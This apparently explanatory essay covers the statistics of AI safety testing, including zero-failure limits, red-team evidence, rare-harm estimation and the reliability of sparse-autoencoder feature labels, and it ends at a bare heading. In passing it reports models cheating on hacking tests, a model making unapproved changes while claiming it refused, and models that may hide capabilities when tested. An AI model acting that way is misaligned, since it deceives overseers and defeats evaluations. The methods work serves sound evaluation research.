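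The UK AI Security Institute's figures on cheating in hacking tests come from 475 runs per model. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. If all the runs were independent, the P value for this gap would be 0.016. A design effect above about 1.5 would make the gap non-significant in an unpaired test. With five runs on each task, a correlation of only 0.13 between runs on the same task would produce a design effect that large.

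## What does a test with no failures prove about rare harms?

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test has an observed harm rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher. The fewer the trials, the higher the true rate could plausibly be. For harms as rare as 1 in 10,000, publicly available safety benchmarks are far too small to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

### The highest rate that fits a clean result

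Let $p$ be the model's true harm rate and $n$ the number of independent trials. Each trial has a probability of $1-p$ of being harmless, so the probability that all of them are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit on $p$ is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$. The right-hand side is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. The limit is therefore about $3/n$, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

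| Trials, all clean | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |

If a model does no harm in 20 trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 7, at 95% confidence. With no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper limit is 1 in 174, and with none on 2,100 prompts it is 1 in 701. These limits are one-sided because only the upper end matters here. A two-sided 95% interval for 520 trials would extend to about 1 in 141.

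The rule has a long history in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advised surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

An upper limit is deliberately cautious, so using it to make a decision can lead to a poor choice, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose an old model gave five harmful answers in 2,000 trials and a new one gave none in 520. The upper limits on their harm rates are 0.53% and 0.57%, so a developer who compared them would keep the old model. But if all harm rates were equally plausible beforehand, there is a 75% probability that the new model's rate is lower. The paper recommends including existing knowledge in the starting assumption and using the full range of plausible rates.

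The limit also covers only the harms that the scoring detects. If a judge catches half of all harmful answers, the limit on the true rate doubles. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) describes a model family that made an unapproved change while stating that it had refused. Khurdi found the damage by comparing the database before and after each run. A judge that read only the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe.

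### False certification

A false certification occurs when a model whose true rate of harm is above the acceptable level produces no failures in a test. If the true rate is $p$ and the test has $n$ trials, the probability of this is $(1-p)^n$. Kaur calculated this probability for a range of rates and test sizes.

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
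| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that does harm once in 1,000 answers has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites in Kaur's audit contains. If the harm rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes 29,956 prompts. If the rate is 1 in 100, it takes only 299, and seven of the eight suites have that many. When prompts are similar to one another, the chance of passing without a failure is higher at each of these rates and test sizes, as in any clustered test.

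The probability that a model with a clean result is unsafe also depends on how common unsafe models are, so the table doesn't give it. Suppose 10% of models have a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and the rest never do harm. Among models with no failures on a 520-prompt test, about 6% are unsafe, compared with 10% of all models.

The calculation also assumes that the developer tests the model once. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a run of 299 prompts has a 5% chance of producing no failures and falsely certifying the model. A developer who throws out each failed run and tries again with 299 fresh prompts has a 22% chance of getting a clean run within five attempts.

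Testing each item only once can miss harms that a few more trials would reveal. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated business software, typically 8 or 16 times per task, and counted unauthorised, irreversible changes as damage. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run showed no damage 80% of the time on average. For models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, based on only five combinations, fewer than the preregistered minimum of eight.

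No combination did damage on every run. Khurdi's title states this as a general claim, but it rests on a count of zero among the 20 combinations that did any damage. By the formula above, up to 13.9% of such combinations could still do damage on every run. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the 20 involve the same task.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, collected 10,000 answers to each of StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature zero, the judge flagged its answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, the judge flagged at least one answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

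Some of those flags may be mistakes, but judge errors can't explain most of Llama's 74% unless its refusals are much easier to mistake for harm than Olmo's answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one in a set of 10,000 about 63% of the time. However, the same judge scored both models, and Olmo's result implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 1 in 50,000 on its answers.

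### When a clean result outweighs a failure

To measure how much evidence a result carries, Kaur compares its probability under two hypotheses. Suppose a riskier model has harm rate $p_u$ and a safer one has half that rate, $p_s$. The first step is to divide the probability of a clean result from the safer model by its probability from the riskier one:

$$L = \left(\frac{1-p_s}{1-p_u}\right)^n$$

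Multiplying the prior odds that the model is the safer one by the likelihood ratio $L$ gives the odds after a test with no failures. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, $L$ is 13.7, so someone who began with even odds would put a 93% probability on the 0.5% rate.

The second step repeats this for a test with exactly one failure. The riskier model is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt, so the ratio is almost exactly $L/2$. A ratio above 1 favours the safer rate, and a ratio below 1 favours the riskier rate.

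| Rates compared | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer | 6.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer | 1.8 to 1 for the safer |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer | 1.9 to 1 for the riskier |

A clean result is informative when harm is common, because it is surprising, but when harm is rare both models would probably pass, so passing is weak evidence of which one was tested. A single failure would then favor the riskier rate by close to 2 to 1, and never more, because the riskier model fails only twice as often.

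The two results carry equal weight when $L$ equals $2/L$, so $L$ is the square root of 2. For small rates, $L$ is about $e^{np_u/2}$, which puts the crossing at

$$p_u \approx \frac{\ln 2}{n} \approx \frac{0.69}{n}$$

With 520 prompts, the crossing is at a riskier rate of about 1 in 750. Kaur concludes that above the crossing a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure. This is correct but easy to misread. Once the riskier rate exceeds about 1 in 375, a single failure in 520 also favours the safer model, because the riskier one would usually fail more than once. The clean result outweighs a failure that favours the riskier model only when the riskier rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

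If the safer rate is half the riskier one, a test with no failures needs 458 prompts to shift the odds tenfold towards the safer rate when the riskier rate is 1 in 100, 4,602 when it is 1 in 1,000 and 46,049 when it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur also considers a budget of 100,000 independent prompts. Even if none of them produces a failure, the odds of the safer rate won't double if the riskier rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. These requirements are high partly because the safer model still sometimes does the harm. If the alternative is a model that never does it, a tenfold shift at 1 in 1,000 takes 2,302 prompts instead of 4,602.

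### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) frames the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at a dangerous task at or above a threshold rate. The tester rejects it only if a model succeeding at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of producing the observed number of successes or fewer. The developer therefore has to show that the capability is absent, which is harder with a small sample.

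With a threshold of 1%, the model can pass with no successes in 299 trials or at most one in 473. The longer test is more likely to pass a model whose true rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.1%, the model has a 74% chance of passing the first test and a 92% chance of passing the second.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published evaluations and judged several widely cited negative findings underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Someone who thought those claims allowed a higher rate might judge the same findings adequate. The problem is easy to see, though, in a small task set such as Cybench, which has 40 hacking tasks. A model that solved none of them could still solve up to 7.2% of similar tasks.

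They also propose a sequential test, which stops as soon as there is enough evidence and uses on average up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is absent. After every trial, the tester updates a likelihood ratio. When comparing success rates of 0.1% and 1%, for example, the tester multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99 after each failure by the model and divides it by ten after each success. If the tester declares the capability absent only when the ratio reaches 20, a model at or above the 1% threshold has at most a 5% chance of ever passing. With no successes, the test ends after 332 trials instead of 473, and one success adds about 255 more.

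Stopping a test early is valid only if the decision rule accounts for it. A tester who planned 473 trials, checked the results after each one and stopped as soon as they looked favourable would falsely certify more than 5% of models whose true failure rate is at the threshold.

### One success proves a capability

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, whatever the sample size. The tester has to rule out scoring errors, leaked answers and lucky guesses, and reproducing the success helps. In Kaur's terms, if the procedure would produce a false finding 1% of the time when the model is incapable, a finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by at most 100.

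A single success is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed. One success in 50 trials gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 10.5% for the success rate. A rate in that range may be enough for an attacker who can try many times and recognise a good result.

A model's failure at a task doesn't prove that it can't do the task, because a different method might have worked. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of flaws in the original evaluation. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Adding items to the original test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

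Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish upper limits on capabilities. An evaluation can still establish an upper limit on success with a particular method, which is useful when the testers are at least as skilled and well equipped as any likely attacker. Barnett and Thiergart point out that even this isn't enough for a model that might act on its own, because the model might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

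### Red-team campaigns and positive controls

In adaptive red teaming, skilled attackers study each answer and adjust the next attempt instead of working through a fixed list of prompts. Kaur extends the likelihood-ratio argument to this kind of testing by replacing the two harm rates with the procedure's chances of success against an unsafe model, $q_1$, and against an acceptable one, $q_0$.

When an expert sends 100 prompts and chooses each one in light of the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or seed and no shared information. Counting the 100 prompts as separate trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence from a campaign that finds no failures.

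Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models ($q_1$) and 10% of acceptable ones ($q_0$). If it fails, the odds shift towards safety by a factor of $(1-q_0)/(1-q_1) = 0.9/0.1 = 9$. A fixed benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds that far. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and even five such failures would be weaker evidence than one failure of the original campaign. Kaur chose these success rates for illustration, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a procedure informative.

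To estimate $q_1$, testers need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If they can't find the capability in that model, failing to find it in a new model is no evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures detect the capability in them.

Positive controls need adequate samples too. If campaigns succeed in three out of three attempts on the reference model, the lower 95% confidence limit on $q_1$ is only 37%. With $q_0$ at 10%, a failed campaign against a new model might shift the odds by a factor of only 1.4. Showing that $q_1$ is at least 90% would take 29 consecutive successful campaigns. The new model may also detect the test and suppress its capabilities, in which case success against the reference model overstates the procedure's power.

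### Forecasting from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare harms without collecting enormous samples. They start from each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. A query that produces no harm in one attempt may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, so two sets of queries with no observed failures can carry very different risks.

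Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only 1 in $n$ queries exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$ it follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate $C$ and $k$ by fitting a line, on a suitable logarithmic scale, to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation. Suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above one in 100,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls by a sixth, from 13.8 to 11.5. If it falls by another sixth with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 8.0 at 100,000 queries. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 3,000.

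The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that the ten highest values already follow the tail's pattern. Jones and colleagues checked it on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

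These percentages understate how much the large errors matter for safety. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

Most of these checks used the probability of one particular sentence, which researchers can calculate without sampling any answers. In a more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword. The average error was much smaller, at 0.17 orders of magnitude, but the check used at least a million answers.

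No check extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, and none changed the kind of query. Attackers change their queries on purpose, and small changes can matter. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. A forecast needs to be based on test queries that include such variants.

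### Sampling from a more harmful model

Importance sampling makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues apply it to one request at a time. They add a direction to the model's internal activity that makes harmful answers more likely, sample answers from this altered model, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{T(x_i)}{S(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

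Here $T(x_i)$ and $S(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer $x_i$, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the number of answers. Suppose the altered model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000, and the original model was 2,000 times less likely to give each one. The original model's estimated harm rate is 200/2,000 divided by 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

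The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. The altered model must also be able to give every harmful answer the original could. If it rarely produces one kind of harm, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show the error.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, using 10,000 ordinary samples per request as the reference. Importance sampling matched the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests that had no harmful responses in the reference samples, so the check provides little evidence about rates far below 1 in 10,000. Some of their published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion.

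A later comparison was less favourable. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran the method five times on each of three requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run. The average estimates differed from the reference rates by 31%, 44% and 129%. On a separate task with a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the method returned zero in 11% of runs.

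Liu and colleagues propose sampling only from the original model. Their method pauses partway through a batch of answers and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in harm. It then copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the weights so that each group keeps the same total probability. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

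This method missed the same three reference rates by 14%, 16% and 26%. Those errors are smaller than importance sampling's, but the harms were not very rare, with rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Pooling five ordinary samples of 1,024 answers would give typical errors of about 9%, 7% and 28%, so these tests don't show that either method beats ordinary sampling at such rates. On the task with a rate of 1 in 80,000, the best versions of the new method were about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

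The strictest checks come from very small models, which researchers can run on enormous reference samples. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton studied how often random inputs make a model produce a particular token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best overall, but it can fail when it can't find any input that triggers the output. Their alternative splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This produces billions of artificial cases without having to find a trigger, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

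*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the recombining method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, and it often did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombining method could do better because its errors tended to be overestimates. For a catastrophic harm, an auditor may reasonably prefer an estimate that tends to be too high.

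## How much text stands behind a feature's label?

Researchers usually write a feature's label from 10 to 15 short excerpts and test it on 20 or 25. Across a few hundred features, these samples give a good estimate of how well labels perform on average, but they are too small to show that any particular label is right. Safety claims tend to be about particular features, such as one that supposedly represents deception.

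### From excerpts to a score

The features an SAE learns make up its dictionary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that dictionaries usually hold 16,384 to 262,144 features, and that researchers who check features by hand typically look at around a hundred. Language models therefore do most of the labelling, in four steps.

1. Researchers run the model under study over a large collection of text, called a corpus. They record how active the feature is at each token and save excerpts where it is active.
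2. One language model, the explainer, reads some of these excerpts and writes a label of a sentence or two.
3. Another language model, the scorer, reads the label and a set of test excerpts, and predicts where the feature is active.
4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded activity.

Researchers at OpenAI introduced the simulation score in 2023. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced scores that take less compute, including detection and fuzzing.

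| Score | The scorer's task | Result | Value from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the feature is active at each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activity | 0 |
| Detection | Decide whether each excerpt contains what the label describes | Success at separating active from inactive excerpts | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked tokens in each excerpt fit the label | Success at separating correct from incorrect marks | 0.5 |
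| Purity | Rate how clearly each text shows the concept in the label | Average precision, which is high when the texts that show the concept are also those where the feature is most active | Share of texts that show the concept |

When the scorer answers yes or no, the detection score is simply

$$D = \frac{h + c}{2}$$

where $h$ is the share of active excerpts the scorer accepts and $c$ is the share of inactive excerpts it rejects. A scorer that accepts everything gets 0.5.

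### How precise is a score?

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues wrote each label from ten excerpts, then used ten active and ten inactive excerpts for detection. According to Chen's *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features and their labels, uses 20 active and five inactive excerpts in its stored fuzzing tests.

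If the excerpts are independent, the standard error of a detection score is

$$SE = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{m_1} + \frac{c(1-c)}{m_0}}$$

with $m_1$ active and $m_0$ inactive excerpts. The table gives the half-width of a normal 95% interval when the scorer is right 80% of the time on both kinds.

| Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 points |
| 20 | 5 | 20 points |
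| 50 | 50 | 8 points |
| 500 | 500 | 2.5 points |

Neuronpedia's 25 excerpts give a slightly less precise score than ten active and ten inactive excerpts would, because most of the error comes from the five inactive ones. With either design, a label that scores 0.80 could easily have a true score of 0.65 or 0.95.

An average over many features is much more precise than a single feature's score. On one model, van der Ben and colleagues scored 258 features. The detection scores had a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so their average had a margin of error of about one point either way. The size of the dictionary makes almost no difference to this margin. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 features from each SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. With a similar spread, that would give a margin of about two points, even for their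 largest dictionaries of about 260,000 features.

A sample that measures the average well can still miss rare features entirely, just as a short test can miss a rare harm.

The samples also leave out features that are hard to test. Van der Ben and colleagues had to draw 2,000 candidates to find about 250 active features in one dictionary. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) drew 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061. The researchers dropped features that were active in too few excerpts, or that often stopped being active when the excerpts were shortened. Average scores from such samples apply to features that are active more often and more reliably.

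Scoring labels costs more than generating them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that an automated labelling run on 540 features cost about $50, of which $45 went on scoring. At that rate, labelling and scoring a dictionary of a million features would cost about $93,000. But a safety claim usually concerns a handful of features, and scoring them on ten times as many excerpts would cost less than a dollar per feature.

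### What the strongest excerpts leave out

The explainer usually reads the excerpts in which the feature is most active. Suppose a feature is active in 1,000 excerpts, of which the strongest 100 are about tennis and the other 900 are about sport in general. An explainer that read the ten strongest would label the feature "tennis". That label would score nearly perfectly on a test that used ten other strong excerpts and ten random ones, even though it is wrong for 90% of the excerpts in which the feature is active.

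Random inactive excerpts also make it hard to notice labels that are too broad. If a feature is specific to tennis, the label "sport" will still separate tennis excerpts from random text, because most random text isn't about any sport.

Van der Ben and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the excerpts that most strongly activated a feature were concise and specific but did not cover its full range of activity. Choosing excerpts at random produced labels that covered more contexts, while choosing them from each level of activity could make labels too broad. Showing the explainer more excerpts raised scores slightly, though possibly because the labels became more general.

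Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, test the limits of a label directly. A language model writes prompts that fit the label and others that fall just outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of $a$, the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and $b$, the share of near misses that do not:

$$S = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A label that passes every fitting prompt but only half the near misses scores 0.67. On 100 features, labels from an earlier automated method scored 78%, and labels that an agent had repeatedly tested and revised scored 91%.

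### Similar text that leaves the feature inactive

A feature can have a label that scores well and still be inactive on much of the text that seems to fit that label. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it activates on text similar to excerpts known to activate it. To measure this, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 such excerpts for each feature, without the label, and had it write ten similar texts. They then counted how many of those texts activated the feature.

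Of 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on five or fewer of ten new texts, including 23 that were active on two or fewer. Chance could explain some of the 82. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 80%, about 44 would still be active on five or fewer texts. But fewer than one would be active on two or fewer, so at least some of the 23 must have poor sensitivity.

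To check whether the new texts failed because they weren't similar enough to the original excerpts, Tian and colleagues had raters compare 62 of the failed texts with the originals. The raters didn't know where each text came from. They called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of 24 genuine excerpts, and only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. With samples this small, the true gap could be as large as about 22 points, but even a gap that large wouldn't explain why a feature misses nearly every text.

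One known cause is feature absorption, in which a narrower feature activates in place of a broader one on some inputs. For example, a "mathematics" feature may be inactive on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got larger.

Poor sensitivity is a serious problem for a feature used as an alarm. The excerpts for a "harmful requests" feature might all be harmful requests, yet the feature could fail to activate on half of the harmful requests that users send. Ten test texts are too few to show that a feature is reliable enough for this use. Even if all ten activate it, the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit on its sensitivity is 74%.

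### Drawing ten different excerpts

Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much a feature's score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They used SAEs for two models, the small research model Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss model about 50 times larger. They calculated all four scores for up to about 250 features per experiment and varied one choice at a time:

- the corpus, which was either the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), a second collection of web text, Wikipedia or computer code
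- the draw, meaning which ten excerpts they picked at random from the 100 strongest
- the explainer, which was either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, for which they compared each label with three paraphrases

Their measure of reliability is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

$$R = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

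Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same feature. Values above 0.75 count as good and values below 0.5 as poor. At zero, a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. Each cell gives the result for Pythia first, then Apertus.

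| Choice varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Low reliability across corpora can be legitimate, because a feature may work differently in code and in prose. The draw should not matter, but reliability across draws was near zero for simulation and purity, even though the labels hardly changed. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to a label about algebraic equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

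The test's small size may be part of the problem. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but the prompt it prints asks for one number per text. If there is no real relationship, a correlation has a standard error of 0.33 over 10 texts and 0.23 over 20. Within each draw, simulation scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 across features, so much of that spread could be noise.

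The draws also differed in a way that random selection doesn't explain. If each feature's excerpts were picked separately at random, the average simulation score over more than 200 features would barely change between draws. On Pythia it ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, and on Apertus the five draws had similar averages and ranked in the same order. Something in each draw must have affected all the features together, perhaps a shared random seed that picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, removing these shifts raises the reliability of simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, which is still very poor.

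Detection scores show most clearly that an average can stay steady while the scores of individual features change. On Apertus, the average was between 0.599 and 0.604 in all five draws, but the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than two random lists of ten from the 159 features would, which is fewer than one shared feature on average. When only the wording of the labels changed, about nine of the top ten stayed the same. A researcher who picks the ten best-scoring features from a single draw for closer study is therefore choosing almost at random. A later section covers the further problem created by searching thousands of features for the best one.

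Averaging over more draws would help. If draws are independent, the reliability of an average over $k$ of them is

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

Raising the detection figure on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws, or 140 active excerpts. On Apertus it would take about 40 draws. These are rough estimates, and van der Ben and colleagues did not test larger samples.

### Comparing SAE designs

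Researchers often use label scores to argue that one SAE design is better than another. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three designs and estimated the shares of score variation that came from the design and from each of the four testing choices, leaving out stable differences between features. On Pythia, the design accounted for at most 2% of this variation, while the draw accounted for 50% in simulation scores. The design's largest share was 15%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 46%.

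The shares depend on which alternatives the researchers compared. Including computer code among the corpora makes the choice of corpus look more important, and including a very bad SAE would make the choice of design look more important. Some differences between designs were not trivial. On Pythia, one design averaged 0.76 on simulation and another 0.60, a gap far larger than chance would usually produce with a few hundred features. But the average for a single design moved four times as far between draws.

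If a draw shifts all scores equally, testing both SAEs on the same draw cancels the shift, just as pairing removes the shared difficulty of test items. The results therefore cast the most doubt on comparisons between scores from different papers. The results come from one scorer and one layer of each model, so other set-ups may be more or less stable.

### A rule that never reads the label

Chen found that a simple program could beat the language-model scorers in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests without reading any labels. The program only counts marks.

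In an active excerpt, Neuronpedia's software marks every token with at least 30% of the excerpt's peak activity, an average of 1.9 tokens. An inactive excerpt has no such tokens, so the software marks some at random. The number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. This count includes weakly active tokens, so inactive excerpts have more marks, 3.6 on average. Chen's rule answers "no" when an excerpt has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive excerpts, and "yes" otherwise. Over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small, the rule scored 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

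The rule has an unfair advantage because Chen supplies the number of marks in inactive excerpts. Another rule uses only the excerpts, and answers "yes" whenever an excerpt has fewer marks than the highest count in the test. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, this rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The result for a second model, with only 27 stored tests, was inconclusive. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from a published version of the software.

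Other tests have similar flaws. In 91% of Neuronpedia's active excerpts, activity peaks at the ninth of 17 tokens. A rule that predicts activity only at that position, again without using a label, gets an average correlation of 0.73 in a simulation test.

Chen did not find that language models exploit the marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive excerpts had the same pattern of marks, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score of one language model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed by only 0.001. A published difference between two dictionaries also stayed almost the same on the rebuilt test.

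Chen also did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. For 49 features, scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on natural text without the position cue, and a preregistered test found no evidence that the cue reordered the features. But that test had little power. When Chen planted a cue in half of 43 features, the test detected it in none of 200 attempts.

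A fuzzing score of 0.84 is weak evidence about a label if a rule that doesn't use the label can score 0.90 on the same excerpts. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if the scorer beats the best such rule with the feature's own label and fails to beat it with a label from another feature. Labels can be informative by this standard. On natural text, a commercial model called Jev had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones, while rules based on position scored close to zero.

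### Random models and random features

Even an accurate label may describe something the model never learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing from text. They compared these SAEs with SAEs for the fully trained models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. A third version, which received fresh random noise in place of each token, scored close to chance, so the test could distinguish features with no consistent meaning. If scores vary between features about as much as in the Pythia experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the sample of 100 features per SAE would give 80% power to detect an average difference of about four points, which is enough to rule out a large gap but not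 a small one.

A random network can still produce features with accurate labels because it preserves some of the structure of its input. The same word always enters the network as the same numbers, so a feature may respond to one word and have an accurate label such as "the word 'river'". Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few distinct tokens. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The fuzzing score did not reflect this difference.

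*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomised part of the SAE instead of the model, fixing that part at random values and training only the rest. These partly random SAEs did only 3% to 8% worse than fully trained ones at predicting properties of text from their five most useful features. A version that allowed small adjustments to the random directions reconstructed the model's activity about as well as fully trained SAEs, and sometimes better. These results show that other common measures of SAE quality have the same weakness as label scores.

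The two studies show that a researcher who reports a high score should also report what a random version scores on the same test. They don't show that features in trained models are meaningless. Even when a model outscores the random version, a second SAE might not find the same features, a question that a later section covers.

### What a good score supports

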